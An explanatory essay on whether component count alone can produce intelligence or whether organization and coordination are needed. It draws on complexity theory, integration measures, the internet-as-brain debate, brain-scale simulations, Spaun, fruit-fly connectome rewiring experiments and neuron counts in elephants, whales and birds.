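# Is network complexity enough for intelligence, or must its parts be coordinated?

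## The question and the ideas it rests on

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems of many kinds, including new ones. Human brains have it, and language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) now show a good deal of it. Both consist of an enormous number of small parts, neurons in a brain and numbers in a language model, none of which can solve much alone. Researchers in neuroscience, computing and the study of complex systems have long disagreed about where the ability of the whole comes from. Some think a network with enough parts and connections will become intelligent. Others reply that unrelated processes don't form a mind, however many there are, and that intelligence depends on how the parts work together. The dispute bears on forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, because anyone who predicts its arrival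 by counting transistors or synapses is assuming that quantity is enough.

W. Daniel Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors. His *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988) clearly states the hope that sheer size could produce intelligence, though he did not share it. The paper starts with snowflakes, which, like whirlpools and water's boiling point, result from fairly simple rules of interaction between water molecules, though the connection is far from obvious. Scientists call such behaviour emergent. If thought emerged from randomly connected neurons in the same way, an engineer could connect enough artificial neurons that the network would reach some "critical mass" and begin to think.

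Hillis saw that this idea appeals to builders because it would let them construct intelligence without first understanding it. He objected that the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to construct such a system and no insight into why it would work. His objection doesn't rule out a critical mass, but hoping for one is useless as a plan, because an engineer whose network of a billion units does nothing cannot tell whether a billion was too few or the wiring was wrong.

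Still, Hillis thought that a little understanding might achieve a lot. Physicists had simulated fluids with particles that all move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't move this way, but the simulation produced vortices and turbulence because its particles conserved energy and number as real ones do. Hillis added that the people who built this model knew a lot about fluids, and so knew which features to keep. He had also bred programs that sort numbers, in a simulated population of hundreds of thousands. He did not understand in detail how the winners worked, but he had written the rule that decided which programs survived. Both results depended largely on having many parts, but also on rules that somebody had chosen with care. Hillis guessed that an emergent network would only be a substrate, which people would then have to teach like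 a child.

### Five things that come apart

Arguments about critical mass tend to conflate several properties of a system. The simplest is component count, which is the number of neurons, synapses, transistors or parameters the system has, regardless of what they do. (A parameter is a number in a neural network that is adjusted during training.) A warehouse full of loose transistors has a very high component count.

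Network complexity is the size and intricacy of the connections among a system's parts. We can measure it by the number of connections or by the length of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild the network. By the second measure, a string of a million zeros is simple because a few words specify it. A record of a million coin tosses is about as complex as a string of that length can be, because it almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A network can likewise be highly complex in this sense simply because it is disordered. If an engineer used coin tosses to wire together as many neurons as a brain has, the result would need a longer description than the brain does, because the brain's wiring has regularities that the random wiring lacks.

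Integration is the degree to which the states of a system's parts depend on one another. A system with zero integration is an aggregate of independent processes. Coordination also requires the parts to divide, time and combine their work to serve a shared task. A thousand clocks that follow one radio signal are highly integrated but not coordinated, because they do not divide a task among themselves. Neuroscientists do not always distinguish the two. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue*, for example, describes integration as the degree to which the activities of neurons are "coordinated". Intelligence also differs from coordination, since a car assembly line can coordinate its stations very well and still solve only one problem.

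A system's architecture determines which parts can influence which others, and so limits what the parts can coordinate on. Engineers may design it, evolution may produce it, or the system may learn it.

### Organization against number

The idea that arrangement matters more than number is older than most of AI. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, sorted scientific problems by the kind of complexity they involve. Physics before 1900 dealt mostly with problems of simplicity, such as the path of one ball on a billiard table. The calculation becomes unmanageable with ten or fifteen balls, but it becomes easier again with millions, because statistics can supply averages such as how many balls hit a given stretch of rail each second or how far a ball travels between collisions. Weaver called this disorganized complexity, where each ball behaves erratically but the whole has orderly average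 properties. Life insurance companies stay solvent on the same principle.

The statistics hold only while the balls move haphazardly. If someone lines them up parallel to one side rail and sends them all off at right angles to the row, the balls never collide with one another. The averages then no longer apply, even though the number of balls is the same.

Weaver placed the problems of organized complexity between the problem of one billiard ball and that of millions of erratic ones. They involve a sizable number of factors that form an interrelated whole, such as how a gene works, what sets the price of wheat, or why a labour union acts as it does. He was explicit that their essential feature is organization, not the number of variables. This is a problem for the critical-mass hope, because Weaver also observed that statistical methods become more precise as the number of variables grows.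 Adding balls to a disorganized table makes its averages more predictable but doesn't produce any new kind of behaviour. A random network of neurons differs from a billiard table because its connections persist, but anyone who expects it to think still needs to explain how persistent random connections become organized.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that Weaver's organized complexity usually takes the form of a hierarchy, in which systems are composed of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. He illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the telephone rings. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on. Simon estimated that if the risk of interruption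 is one in a hundred each time a part is added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Complex things that arise step by step will therefore tend to consist of stable units.

Simon calls the usual relationship between a system's parts near decomposability. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has nearly one temperature. Each subsystem thus behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's long-run changes.

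A nearly decomposable system is between an aggregate and a system in which everything depends on everything else. Its parts can work mostly alone and still belong to one system, so we have to ask how strongly they are connected and over what span of time. Simon admitted that people may be largely unable to understand important systems that are complex but not hierarchic, if any exist. The hierarchies that scientists see may therefore partly reflect what scientists are able to see. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his view of social complexity "significantly incomplete" compared with later theories of adaptive systems, whose assumptions he never took up.

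### Measuring integration

Integration has an exact definition, which starts from entropy. The entropy of a variable $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

and it measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about $X$ before looking. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads 0 bits. The integration of a system with parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

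$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

*Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* (Barranca, 2025) uses this name for the quantity and notes that it is zero only when the parts are statistically independent. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) uses the older name, total correlation, and explains it as the amount by which describing each part separately overstates the uncertainty about the whole.

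A four-bit example is enough to show how it behaves. In each row below, every bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parts' entropies always add up to 4.

| Arrangement of the four bits | Possible joint states | Entropy of the whole (bits) | Integration (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Two pairs, each a bit and its copy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One bit and three copies of it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
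| Three independent bits, and a fourth that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The four copies have the highest integration but store the least information. They can only be 0000 or 1111, so together they store a single yes or no, while four independent bits could store any number from 0 to 15. Integration therefore does not measure ability. It also does not distinguish one system from several, since the two pairs score 2 bits even though they are independent of each other.

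The odd-or-even arrangement scores only 1 bit, yet it is the only one in which a bit holds the result of a calculation on the others. Any three of its bits look independent, and an observer can detect the dependence only by seeing all four. Pérez-Reche makes the same contrast with three bits, where copies give 2 bits of integration and the odd-or-even rule gives 1. He distinguishes redundancy (the same information repeated) from synergy (information that only the combination carries). He also warns that no measure of this kind identifies the mechanism behind a dependence. For example, two thermometers in one room rise and fall together although neither influences the other.

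Neuroscientists wanted a measure of complexity that would not be high merely because parts of a network copied one another. *A measure for brain complexity* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1994) proposed neural complexity, which is high when small groups of neurons are relatively independent but large groups are not. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, later came out of the same line of work. *Spatial Embedding and Complexity* (Buckley and Bullock, 2007) tested whether neural complexity is high in a popular kind of network called a "small world", which has tight local clusters and short paths across the network. Buckley and Bullock started with a ring of 256 nodes, each connected to its ten nearest neighbours, and rewired a growing share of the connections at random. A little rewiring creates a small world, but neural complexity fell steadily as more connections were rewired.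 The simulated networks received only background noise and had no task, so even a high score would be little evidence of what a network can do.

### Four positions

The simplest position is that a large enough network will be intelligent with almost any wiring. On this view, intelligence appears at a threshold, much as water boils at a certain temperature. Such thresholds are real and hard to predict from the rules that molecules follow, so not being able to foresee how a large network would think doesn't prove that it wouldn't. The position's weakness, as Hillis points out, is that it doesn't explain why a network that passes the threshold should think.

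The position becomes much stronger if the network can learn. Alan Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, defined "unorganised machines" and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is one. Turing described how to educate such machines with rewards and punishments, and in one case continued until the machine's organization resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory. The present-day version of this position is the scaling view of language models. Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, describes it as the belief that current architectures may be sufficient, given more computing power, more data and better training. Defenders of this view can fully agree with Weaver that organization matters and argue that learning supplies it.

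Chang disagrees. He regards a language model as a store of patterns that is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and argues that builders must add a coordinating layer on top. This layer would pick out the patterns relevant to a task, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of earlier commitments, and decide when to assert, revise or refuse. Chang and supporters of the scaling view differ over whether training can produce such a layer inside the network. He holds that even training on long chains of reasoning yields only a fluent imitation of deliberation.

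Alternatively, loosely connected specialists may be enough. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) gives an early version of this idea, describing the mind as made of small mindless processes called agents (today the word usually means a language model that uses tools over repeated steps to pursue a goal). When a person carries a cup of tea across a room, one process grips, another balances, and another steers the arm, and each works largely independently of the others. But Minsky said that such processes produce intelligence only when joined "in certain very special ways", and that explaining each one separately is not enough. Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* treats the society metaphor as only a starting point, which leaves open how such societies are organized.

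The modern version replaces Minsky's processes with whole AI systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of systems with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. There is a precedent in human groups. Weaver described wartime teams that combined mathematicians with physiologists and psychologists to work on problems such as protecting convoys, and he judged each team to be much more than the sum of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organizations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes with specialization.

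It is unsettled how loose the connections can be. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an operator could tip a population of agents into organized collective work by improving the routing, protocols and channels between them, without changing any agent. If that is right, the specialists' position and Chang's are closer than they look, and differ over how much coordination a group needs and whether anyone has to design it.

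Different evidence would weaken each position. A system with a vast number of components and no ability would count heavily against size alone, but not against the other positions. The scaling view would be weaker if networks grew and learned from ever more data but still lacked some kind of coordination that a designed layer then provided. If plain training provided that coordination, it would count against Chang's view. The best test of the loose-specialists view is to compare the same specialists on the same tasks, with and without close coordination.

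## The internet and brain-sized simulations

The internet and some brain simulations have already matched the human brain in number of parts. The internet reached that size unplanned as people bought computers and connected them, while engineers deliberately built simulations that large by filling supercomputers with model neurons. Neither became intelligent, which seems to be evidence against the idea that a network only needs to be large enough. The strength of that evidence depends on which parts people counted, and on whether either system ever had a chance to learn anything or to show that it had.

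### Counting the internet

Kelly (2005) made an early and confident version of the comparison in *We Are the Web*, an article in the technology magazine *Wired*. He treated the internet, its attached devices and its users as one planet-sized computer, which he called the Machine. He likened web pages to neurons and hyperlinks to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. By his figures, the Web and the brain each had hundreds of billions of "neurons", but a page had only dozens of links where a neuron has thousands of synapses. That gave the Web about a trillion links and the brain a hundred times as many. Kelly added that the Web was doubling in size every few years while brains were not growing. Seven doublings would be enough to close the hundredfold gap in links.

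Kelly also counted transistors. A billion personal computers with a billion transistors each have 10<sup>18</sup> in total, and by that measure he considered the Machine already more complex than a brain. According to Kelly, even Hillis, who in 1988 had objected to waiting for a critical mass, now expected the first real AI to emerge from the internet rather than from a single supercomputer. In Kelly's account, people teach the Machine the names of things by tagging photographs, and their 100 billion clicks a day teach it what they find important. By 2015, he wrote, the network would have enough complexity "to begin to learn", and would predict faults in its lines instead of only routing around them.

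In his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski assumed that each synapse stores about a byte and predicted that the internet would pass the brain's raw capacity for storage and communication by 2015. According to Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that several billion computers, with hundreds of millions of transistors each, had about 10<sup>18</sup> transistors in total, a thousand times the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.

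The counts for both the internet and the brain are rough. Kelly and Koch reached the same total for the internet seven years apart because Kelly assumed fewer computers with more transistors in each. Kelly's figures imply 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in the brain, while Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) cite two textbook estimates in *10¹⁴*, 0.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, the higher from an earlier book by Koch. A lower figure for the brain would only increase the internet's lead, which is already large on the count alone.

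### Whether it might wake up

Slate's question was about consciousness, which the article defines as there being something that it "feels like" to be a thing. Consciousness and intelligence can exist without each other. Koch readily counts dogs as conscious, though they cannot do algebra. A chess program solves hard problems, but few people suppose that it feels anything. An opinion on whether the internet could become conscious is therefore not an opinion on whether it could think, although some of the same reasons may apply to both questions.

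Koch answered that the internet could be conscious in principle, and that it might feel like something to be the internet even now. He reasoned that a single nerve cell feels nothing, yet 100 billion of them together feel pain and see blue, so knowing that each computer feels nothing tells us little about whether the whole network does. He acknowledged that the internet's architecture is very different from the brain's, and said that the prospect doesn't worry him.

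The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Koch that the internet could be the physical basis of a "planetary mind", but thought the differences between its architecture and a brain's made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". Brains have connections organized for specific purposes, and human brains share features that even chimpanzee brains lack. Dennett asked how likely it was that a network built for other purposes would happen to have enough of these features. The physicist Sean Carroll thought the internet could have the computational capacity of a conscious brain, but he saw nothing pushing it towards consciousness, whereas natural selection had worked on brains for millions of generations.

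The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, responding to the interviews on the website Science 2.0, asked why ecosystems aren't conscious if complexity is enough for consciousness. He concluded that consciousness must require a particular type of complexity. Koch later made a similar point in a *Wired* interview that Carvalho (2014) copied to a mailing list. He raised his count to at least 10<sup>19</sup> transistors, then said that whether the internet is more complex than the brain depends on how integrated it is.

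Dennett's and Carroll's reasons also apply fairly well to intelligence. An animal whose brain solves problems badly tends to leave fewer offspring, so selection keeps improving the arrangement of the whole brain. The internet doesn't reproduce, so it isn't selected in this way. Engineers do keep the designs that work, but they judge a design by whether data arrives, which is a much narrower test than an animal faces.

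### Transistors, synapses and packets

A transistor is a switch, while a synapse is a junction whose strength can change with experience, so it both carries signals and stores what the brain has learned. One synapse is therefore probably worth many transistors. A common kind of fast computer memory uses six transistors to hold one bit, so at Sejnowski's figure of one byte per synapse, it would take 48 transistors just to store one synapse's strength. But dividing the internet's 10<sup>18</sup> transistors by 48 still gives about twenty times the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Transistors also switch far faster than synapses transmit. No plausible conversion between the two would put the brain ahead, so the flaw in the argument must be something else.

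One fault in the count is that it compares transistors, which are parts, with synapses, which are connections. Synapses join neurons across the brain, while a transistor connects only to others in the same machine. The machines are joined by very few lines, often a single cable or radio link each, so for most purposes the 10<sup>18</sup> transistors are several billion separate computers. The result resembles Simon's well-insulated building. The transistors inside one laptop depend on one another from moment to moment, but knowing the state of one person's spreadsheet tells an observer almost nothing about a stranger's. The integration between those two computations is close to zero bits.

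Kelly's hyperlinks at least run across the whole network, but each one is just an address written in a page. Nothing passes along it until a person or program follows it, and following it doesn't change it. A system can learn from a click only if somebody records it. Google did record clicks and links, and Kelly gives it as an example of how the Machine organizes itself. That is real learning, but it happened in software that one company wrote to rank pages.

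Packet routing is a better place to look for coordination, because it involves the whole network. To send an email, a computer cuts the message into packets and labels each with a destination. Each packet crosses about six to ten links, according to Explain that Stuff's *The Internet and the brain*. At each stop, a router looks up the destination in a table and forwards the packet. Routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach and update their tables when a line fails. If packets go missing, the sending computer transmits more slowly.

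The internet's routers are coordinated, in that they divide and time their work for a shared task and adapt when conditions change. But that task is delivery, and the network does not connect the contents of the packets it delivers. A routing table depends on where destinations are and hardly at all on what the packets contain, so the network ends up in much the same state whether it has carried a mathematical proof or a holiday video. Nor do the routers' adjustments build up into a wider skill, since a table only records the current layout.

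When people use the internet to solve a problem together, as the editors of an encyclopedia article do, they do most of the coordinating themselves. Kelly's definition of the Machine includes those people, so the Machine is intelligent because some of its parts are. He was partly right about teaching, since engineers later trained neural networks on captioned pictures and text from the Web. But they built those networks for the purpose, and the internet only supplied the training material.

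An intelligent internet would be easier to notice than a conscious one. An outsider might have no means of detecting consciousness, but intelligence would show up as solved problems. Kelly's deadline of 2015 passed long ago. The network has run for decades with an enormous flow of input, yet it has shown no general ability to solve problems beyond that of the people and programs attached to it. This is fairly strong evidence that size, time and input are not enough to produce intelligence in just any arrangement of parts.

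### Simulations the size of a brain

Simulating neurons avoids the objection that transistors are the wrong kind of part. A typical model neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses, fires a brief pulse called a spike when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. A large enough computer can simulate as many of these neurons as a brain has, given enough time.

Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, ran a brain-sized simulation in 2005. According to his account, reproduced in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the model had 100 billion neurons and almost 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) 30 centimetres square, and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. Izhikevich saw alpha and gamma rhythms, regular waves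 of activity that real brains also produce, and groups of neurons switching between active and quiet states.

IBM joined the competition to build larger brain simulations, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ananthanarayanan (2009) describes two simulations with about a billion neurons each, one wired from measurements of a cat's visual cortex and the other wired randomly, using set probabilities. Wong and colleagues describe a 2012 simulation with about five times as many neurons as a human brain.

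| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | about 4.3 million times | layers of mammalian cortex, with thalamus |
| IBM, 2009, cat wiring | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 643 times, per hertz of average firing rate | measurements from cat visual cortex |
| IBM, 2009, chance wiring | 0.9 billion | 9 trillion | 83 times, per hertz of average firing rate | set probabilities |
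| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 times | 77 regions of the macaque brain |

The 2009 work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Vu's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (2009) reported that it exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, and newspapers soon described it as a cat brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran a rival project, called the claim a hoax in an open letter. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, had been telling journalists that the simulation was cat-*scale*, not a cat brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). According to the same article, nobody at the time could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

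The simulated cortex produced 5 seconds' worth of spikes in 500 seconds. Modha called the simulator a tool for other scientists and compared it to an electron microscope. In *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009), he named brainlike perception, decision making, planning and navigation as the next step, so the model did not yet do any of these.

Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012), in *Compass*, explain how they wired an earlier, smaller version of the 2012 model. They took a database of the long-distance pathways in the macaque monkey's brain, merged its 383 regions down to the 77 with reported connections, and gave each region neurons roughly in proportion to its volume. Where anatomy left them a choice, they spread the connections as widely as possible to put the heaviest load on the computer's communications, which was sensible for testing a machine but would be an odd way to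 build a mind. Each synapse was a single bit, either present or absent. Wong and colleagues ran the full-sized model for 500 one-millisecond steps, and they state that they had not built a realistic simulation of the human brain.

Preissl and colleagues also report that the same simulator recognized characters, classified sounds and steered robots when they configured its neurons for those tasks. The neurons could therefore do useful work, but nobody had configured them to do any in the brain-sized run.

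Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, thinks that runs like these teach scientists more about computers than about brains. They show how memory, communication and power use trade off as a machine grows. Many researchers hoped that more biological detail would lead to cognition, but Colombo argues that they still lack general principles for organizing neurons so that the whole behaves flexibly. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) defend the large simulators as general tools for testing many candidate models. This defence is reasonable, and it implies that a simulator is not itself a theory of how a brain thinks. Engineers are still improving the simulators. Future Timeline's *Human brain-scale simulations move a step closer* (2026) describes a method that sets up large networks on graphics chips more than ten times faster, though fuller human-scale runs are left to future supercomputers.

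### Spaun

In the same month that IBM announced its simulation of 530 billion neurons, a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million (*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith, 2012). Spaun receives a series of small images of characters and responds by writing with a simulated arm. It can copy a digit in the original handwriting, recognize digits, learn which of three choices is rewarded most, repeat a list, count, answer questions about a list, work out a rule from examples, and complete patterns like those in intelligence tests. It can do these eight tasks in any order without adjustment in between.

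The memory task shows how the parts work together. The characters "A3" signal that a list is coming. As each digit appears, the visual part compresses the image into a short pattern of firing. Another part converts this into the pattern that stands for the number, combines it with a pattern for its place in the list, and adds the result to working memory. When a question mark appears, the model's basal ganglia, which select its actions, reroute information from working memory to the motor system. The motor system unpacks the items in turn and writes them out. The other tasks use the same visual, memory and motor parts in different combinations. Eliasmith writes that, in a sense, the complex task Spaun solves is "one of coordination".

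Spaun recognized 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. After an adjustment to make the scores comparable, it scored 88% on the pattern-completion task, compared with 89% for people. IBM's model had about 200,000 times as many neurons but produced no behaviour that could be scored.

In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith attributes the difference between IBM's project and Spaun to organization. He describes IBM's neurons as a largely uniform mass, whereas Spaun's form about twenty areas, each modelled on the anatomy and function of a real one. This is a little unfair to IBM, whose 2012 network had 77 regions with realistic long-distance pathways, though those regions had no particular functions. The connections between areas are part of an architecture, but coordination also requires each area to send something that the next one can use.

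The comparison is a messy test of organization against size, though. Spaun has an eye and an arm, and IBM's network had neither. Eliasmith's team also calculated the strengths of Spaun's connections with optimization methods, so much of what Spaun can do comes from the people who built it. Its eight digit tasks are also far from general intelligence. A later version has 6.3 million neurons and more functions, according to Foresight Institute's *How to Build a Brain*, but its designers extended it, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size alone. A cleaner test would keep the parts, the body and the tasks the same and change only the wiring.

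### The fly's wiring, real and shuffled

Fruit flies make that test possible, because scientists have used electron-microscope images to map the neurons in the adult fly's brain and their connections. Such a map is called a connectome. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model made of simple spiking neurons, with connection strengths taken from a connectome. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on flies confirmed most of the predictions.

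In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* extended this approach to the nerve cord, a fly's rough equivalent of the spinal cord. The model has 172,433 neurons and keeps every setting of the earlier brain model. The researchers connected it to a simulated fly body through two fixed rules and, without training it, placed it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources. It reached 95% of the sources.

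They then rewired the model so that each neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effects but connected to different partners. This network reached 18%. It had the same body as the original and was, if anything, more complex, as measured by the length of its shortest description. Only the arrangement of the connections differed, yet most of the ability disappeared. Of all the cases here, this is the most direct evidence against the view that a large network will work with almost any wiring, although finding a smell is a modest ability and nobody would call the model intelligent.

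How much such a result proves depends on what the shuffle preserves. An unrestricted shuffle destroys all the structure, including the tendency of neurons to connect to their neighbours. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) therefore uses a graded series of shuffles. The strictest exchanges a neuron's outgoing synapses only with others of similar length. If a network still works after the strictest shuffle, the distances between neurons matter more than their exact partners do.

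*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) shows how much can depend on the way a network is shuffled. Park compared a measured connectome with shuffled copies in simulated evolution and found no difference in average fitness over the run. At the last check, the real wiring had lower fitness. This was because shuffling the edges of the network can create a shortcut between the senses and the muscles. When Park rewired the connectome to add such a shortcut, its fitness rose in all ten repetitions, and its behaviour came to depend almost entirely on smell. When he compared the connectome with copies in which only the interior was shuffled, the average difference was close to zero.

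This is a reason for caution about the odour result. The rewired fly may have failed because the shuffle broke a few crucial routes from its smell neurons to its legs, and the arrangement of the other hundred thousand or so neurons may have mattered much less. A control that shuffled only the interior would help to test this explanation. But Park's result doesn't support the view that the number of neurons alone is enough. The shortcut raised fitness without adding neurons, and a control that rewired the same edges without creating shortcuts did no better than the original. Park's experiment instead undermines the assumption that evolved wiring must be the best wiring for whatever task an experimenter chooses.

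*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly brain's wiring to build a network and trained it to move a simulated body. The researchers also trained a random network with the same number of neurons and connections. Sensory, central and motor neurons developed clearly different patterns of activity in the fly-wired network, but behaved much alike in the random one. This is evidence that wiring shapes how a trained network divides its work, though it doesn't establish that the random network moved the body any worse.

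### What the large runs never tested

People who believe in scale can make the good point that nobody trained the brain-sized simulations. Izhikevich's human-sized model had no plasticity, so its synapses could not change, according to his institute's page on *large brain simulations*. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes a far smaller model, with a million neurons, that did have plasticity. IBM's 2009 model had what Vu calls "learning synapses", but it had no senses connected to a world and no task to get better at. The 2012 run covered half a second of simulated time, which is too short for even a newborn baby to learn much.

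If engineers copied an adult human brain perfectly and ran the copy for half a second with no eyes, ears or voice, they would see spikes and perhaps some rhythms, but nothing that looked like intelligence. Because a real human brain would also fail this test, a simulated brain's failure is little evidence about whether it could think. The large runs do show that a network of that size can produce brain-like rhythms without doing anything observably useful, but not what the same network would do after years of input with synapses that adapt.

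Still, accepting this reply means giving up the original critical-mass idea. If a huge network also needs a rule for changing its connections and the right input for that rule, then size is only part of what it needs. That leaves the scaling view, in which learning organizes the network. The internet is consistent with this view because it has had the input and the time, but no rule that adjusts its connections according to how well the whole network solves problems.

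The fly also fits, though less neatly. Its model was "untrained" only in the sense that the researchers did not train it. The connectome is the product of a very long period of evolution, so a believer in learning can say that the training happened before the experiment began. The model could also learn a little more. When the researchers let dopamine weaken certain synapses while the fly foraged, it switched from approaching an odour to turning away from it. Those synapses are at the output of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that links smells to their consequences, and changing them was enough because the rest of the circuit was already in place. A large network that starts with random connections has to learn that circuit as well.

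## The cerebellum and a grid of logic gates

The human cerebellum, which sits under the back of the brain, is a better test of whether size is enough for intelligence than the untrained brain simulations are. It evolved with the rest of the brain, learns throughout life, and constantly receives signals from the body and the cortex. It also contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. Yet neurologists associate it mainly with smooth, well-timed movement and attribute reasoning largely to the cortex. If intelligence depended only on the number of neurons, the cerebellum would do most of a person's thinking.

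The neuron totals are less certain than their wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure of 86 billion to a study of four men's brains, and calculated from its data that the true average could be from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, put the average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Even at the lowest of these totals, the cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex.

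### Elephants, whales and ravens

An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human. For *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues broke down one adult male's brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained those that came from neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. They found 257 billion neurons, 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. The cortex had twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant had 45. The extra neurons may process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

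Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum is the best guide to a species' cognitive ability. By that measure, elephants should be far cleverer than humans. The elephant paper concludes instead that the number in the cortex is what matters. This may be right, but counting only cortical neurons already assumes that where neurons are in the brain matters as well as how many there are.

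Whales may be a problem even for the narrower count. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, counted neurons in small samples of thin slices from the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales from the Faroe Islands, then scaled the result up to the whole neocortex, which is most of the cortex. The average was 37.2 billion, almost twice the human figure from similar methods. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dispute such high numbers. They applied the method used on elephants to half of one minke whale's brain and estimated a quarter as many cortical neurons as an earlier study found from slices. They also predict only about 3 billion for a pilot whale, based on how neuron numbers rise with brain mass in whales and hoofed mammals.

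| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, suspension method | Cortical neurons, slice method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16.3 billion | about 21 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6 to 7 billion | – |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | – |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Pilot whale | 3 to 4.6 kg | about 3 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |
| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion | – |

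Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high slice counts to undersampling, since the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 per pilot whale. But a small random sample mainly makes an estimate noisy, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Noise would be unlikely to produce a tenfold overestimate ten times, so if the slice counts are wrong, there is probably another cause. The suspension method could also be biased, because, as Goriely points out, its stain does not mark every type of neuron. In its favour, it roughly agrees with the slice method about the minke whale's other brain cells, and its neuron count fits the pattern in other mammals. Until someone counts a pilot whale's neurons with both methods, the species is poor evidence for either side.

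If the low whale counts are right, the number of cortical neurons ranks mammals fairly well, but birds don't fit this ranking. In one test of self-control, an animal learns to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and an animal that lunges straight at the food hits the wall. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes a study in which ravens did as well on this test as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times larger. Bird neurons are small and tightly packed, so songbirds and parrots have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same size, but a raven still has perhaps a tenth as many as a chimpanzee. The distribution of neurons also differs between birds and mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons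 in the pallium, their equivalent of the cortex, for each one in the cerebellum, while mammals have about 0.26.

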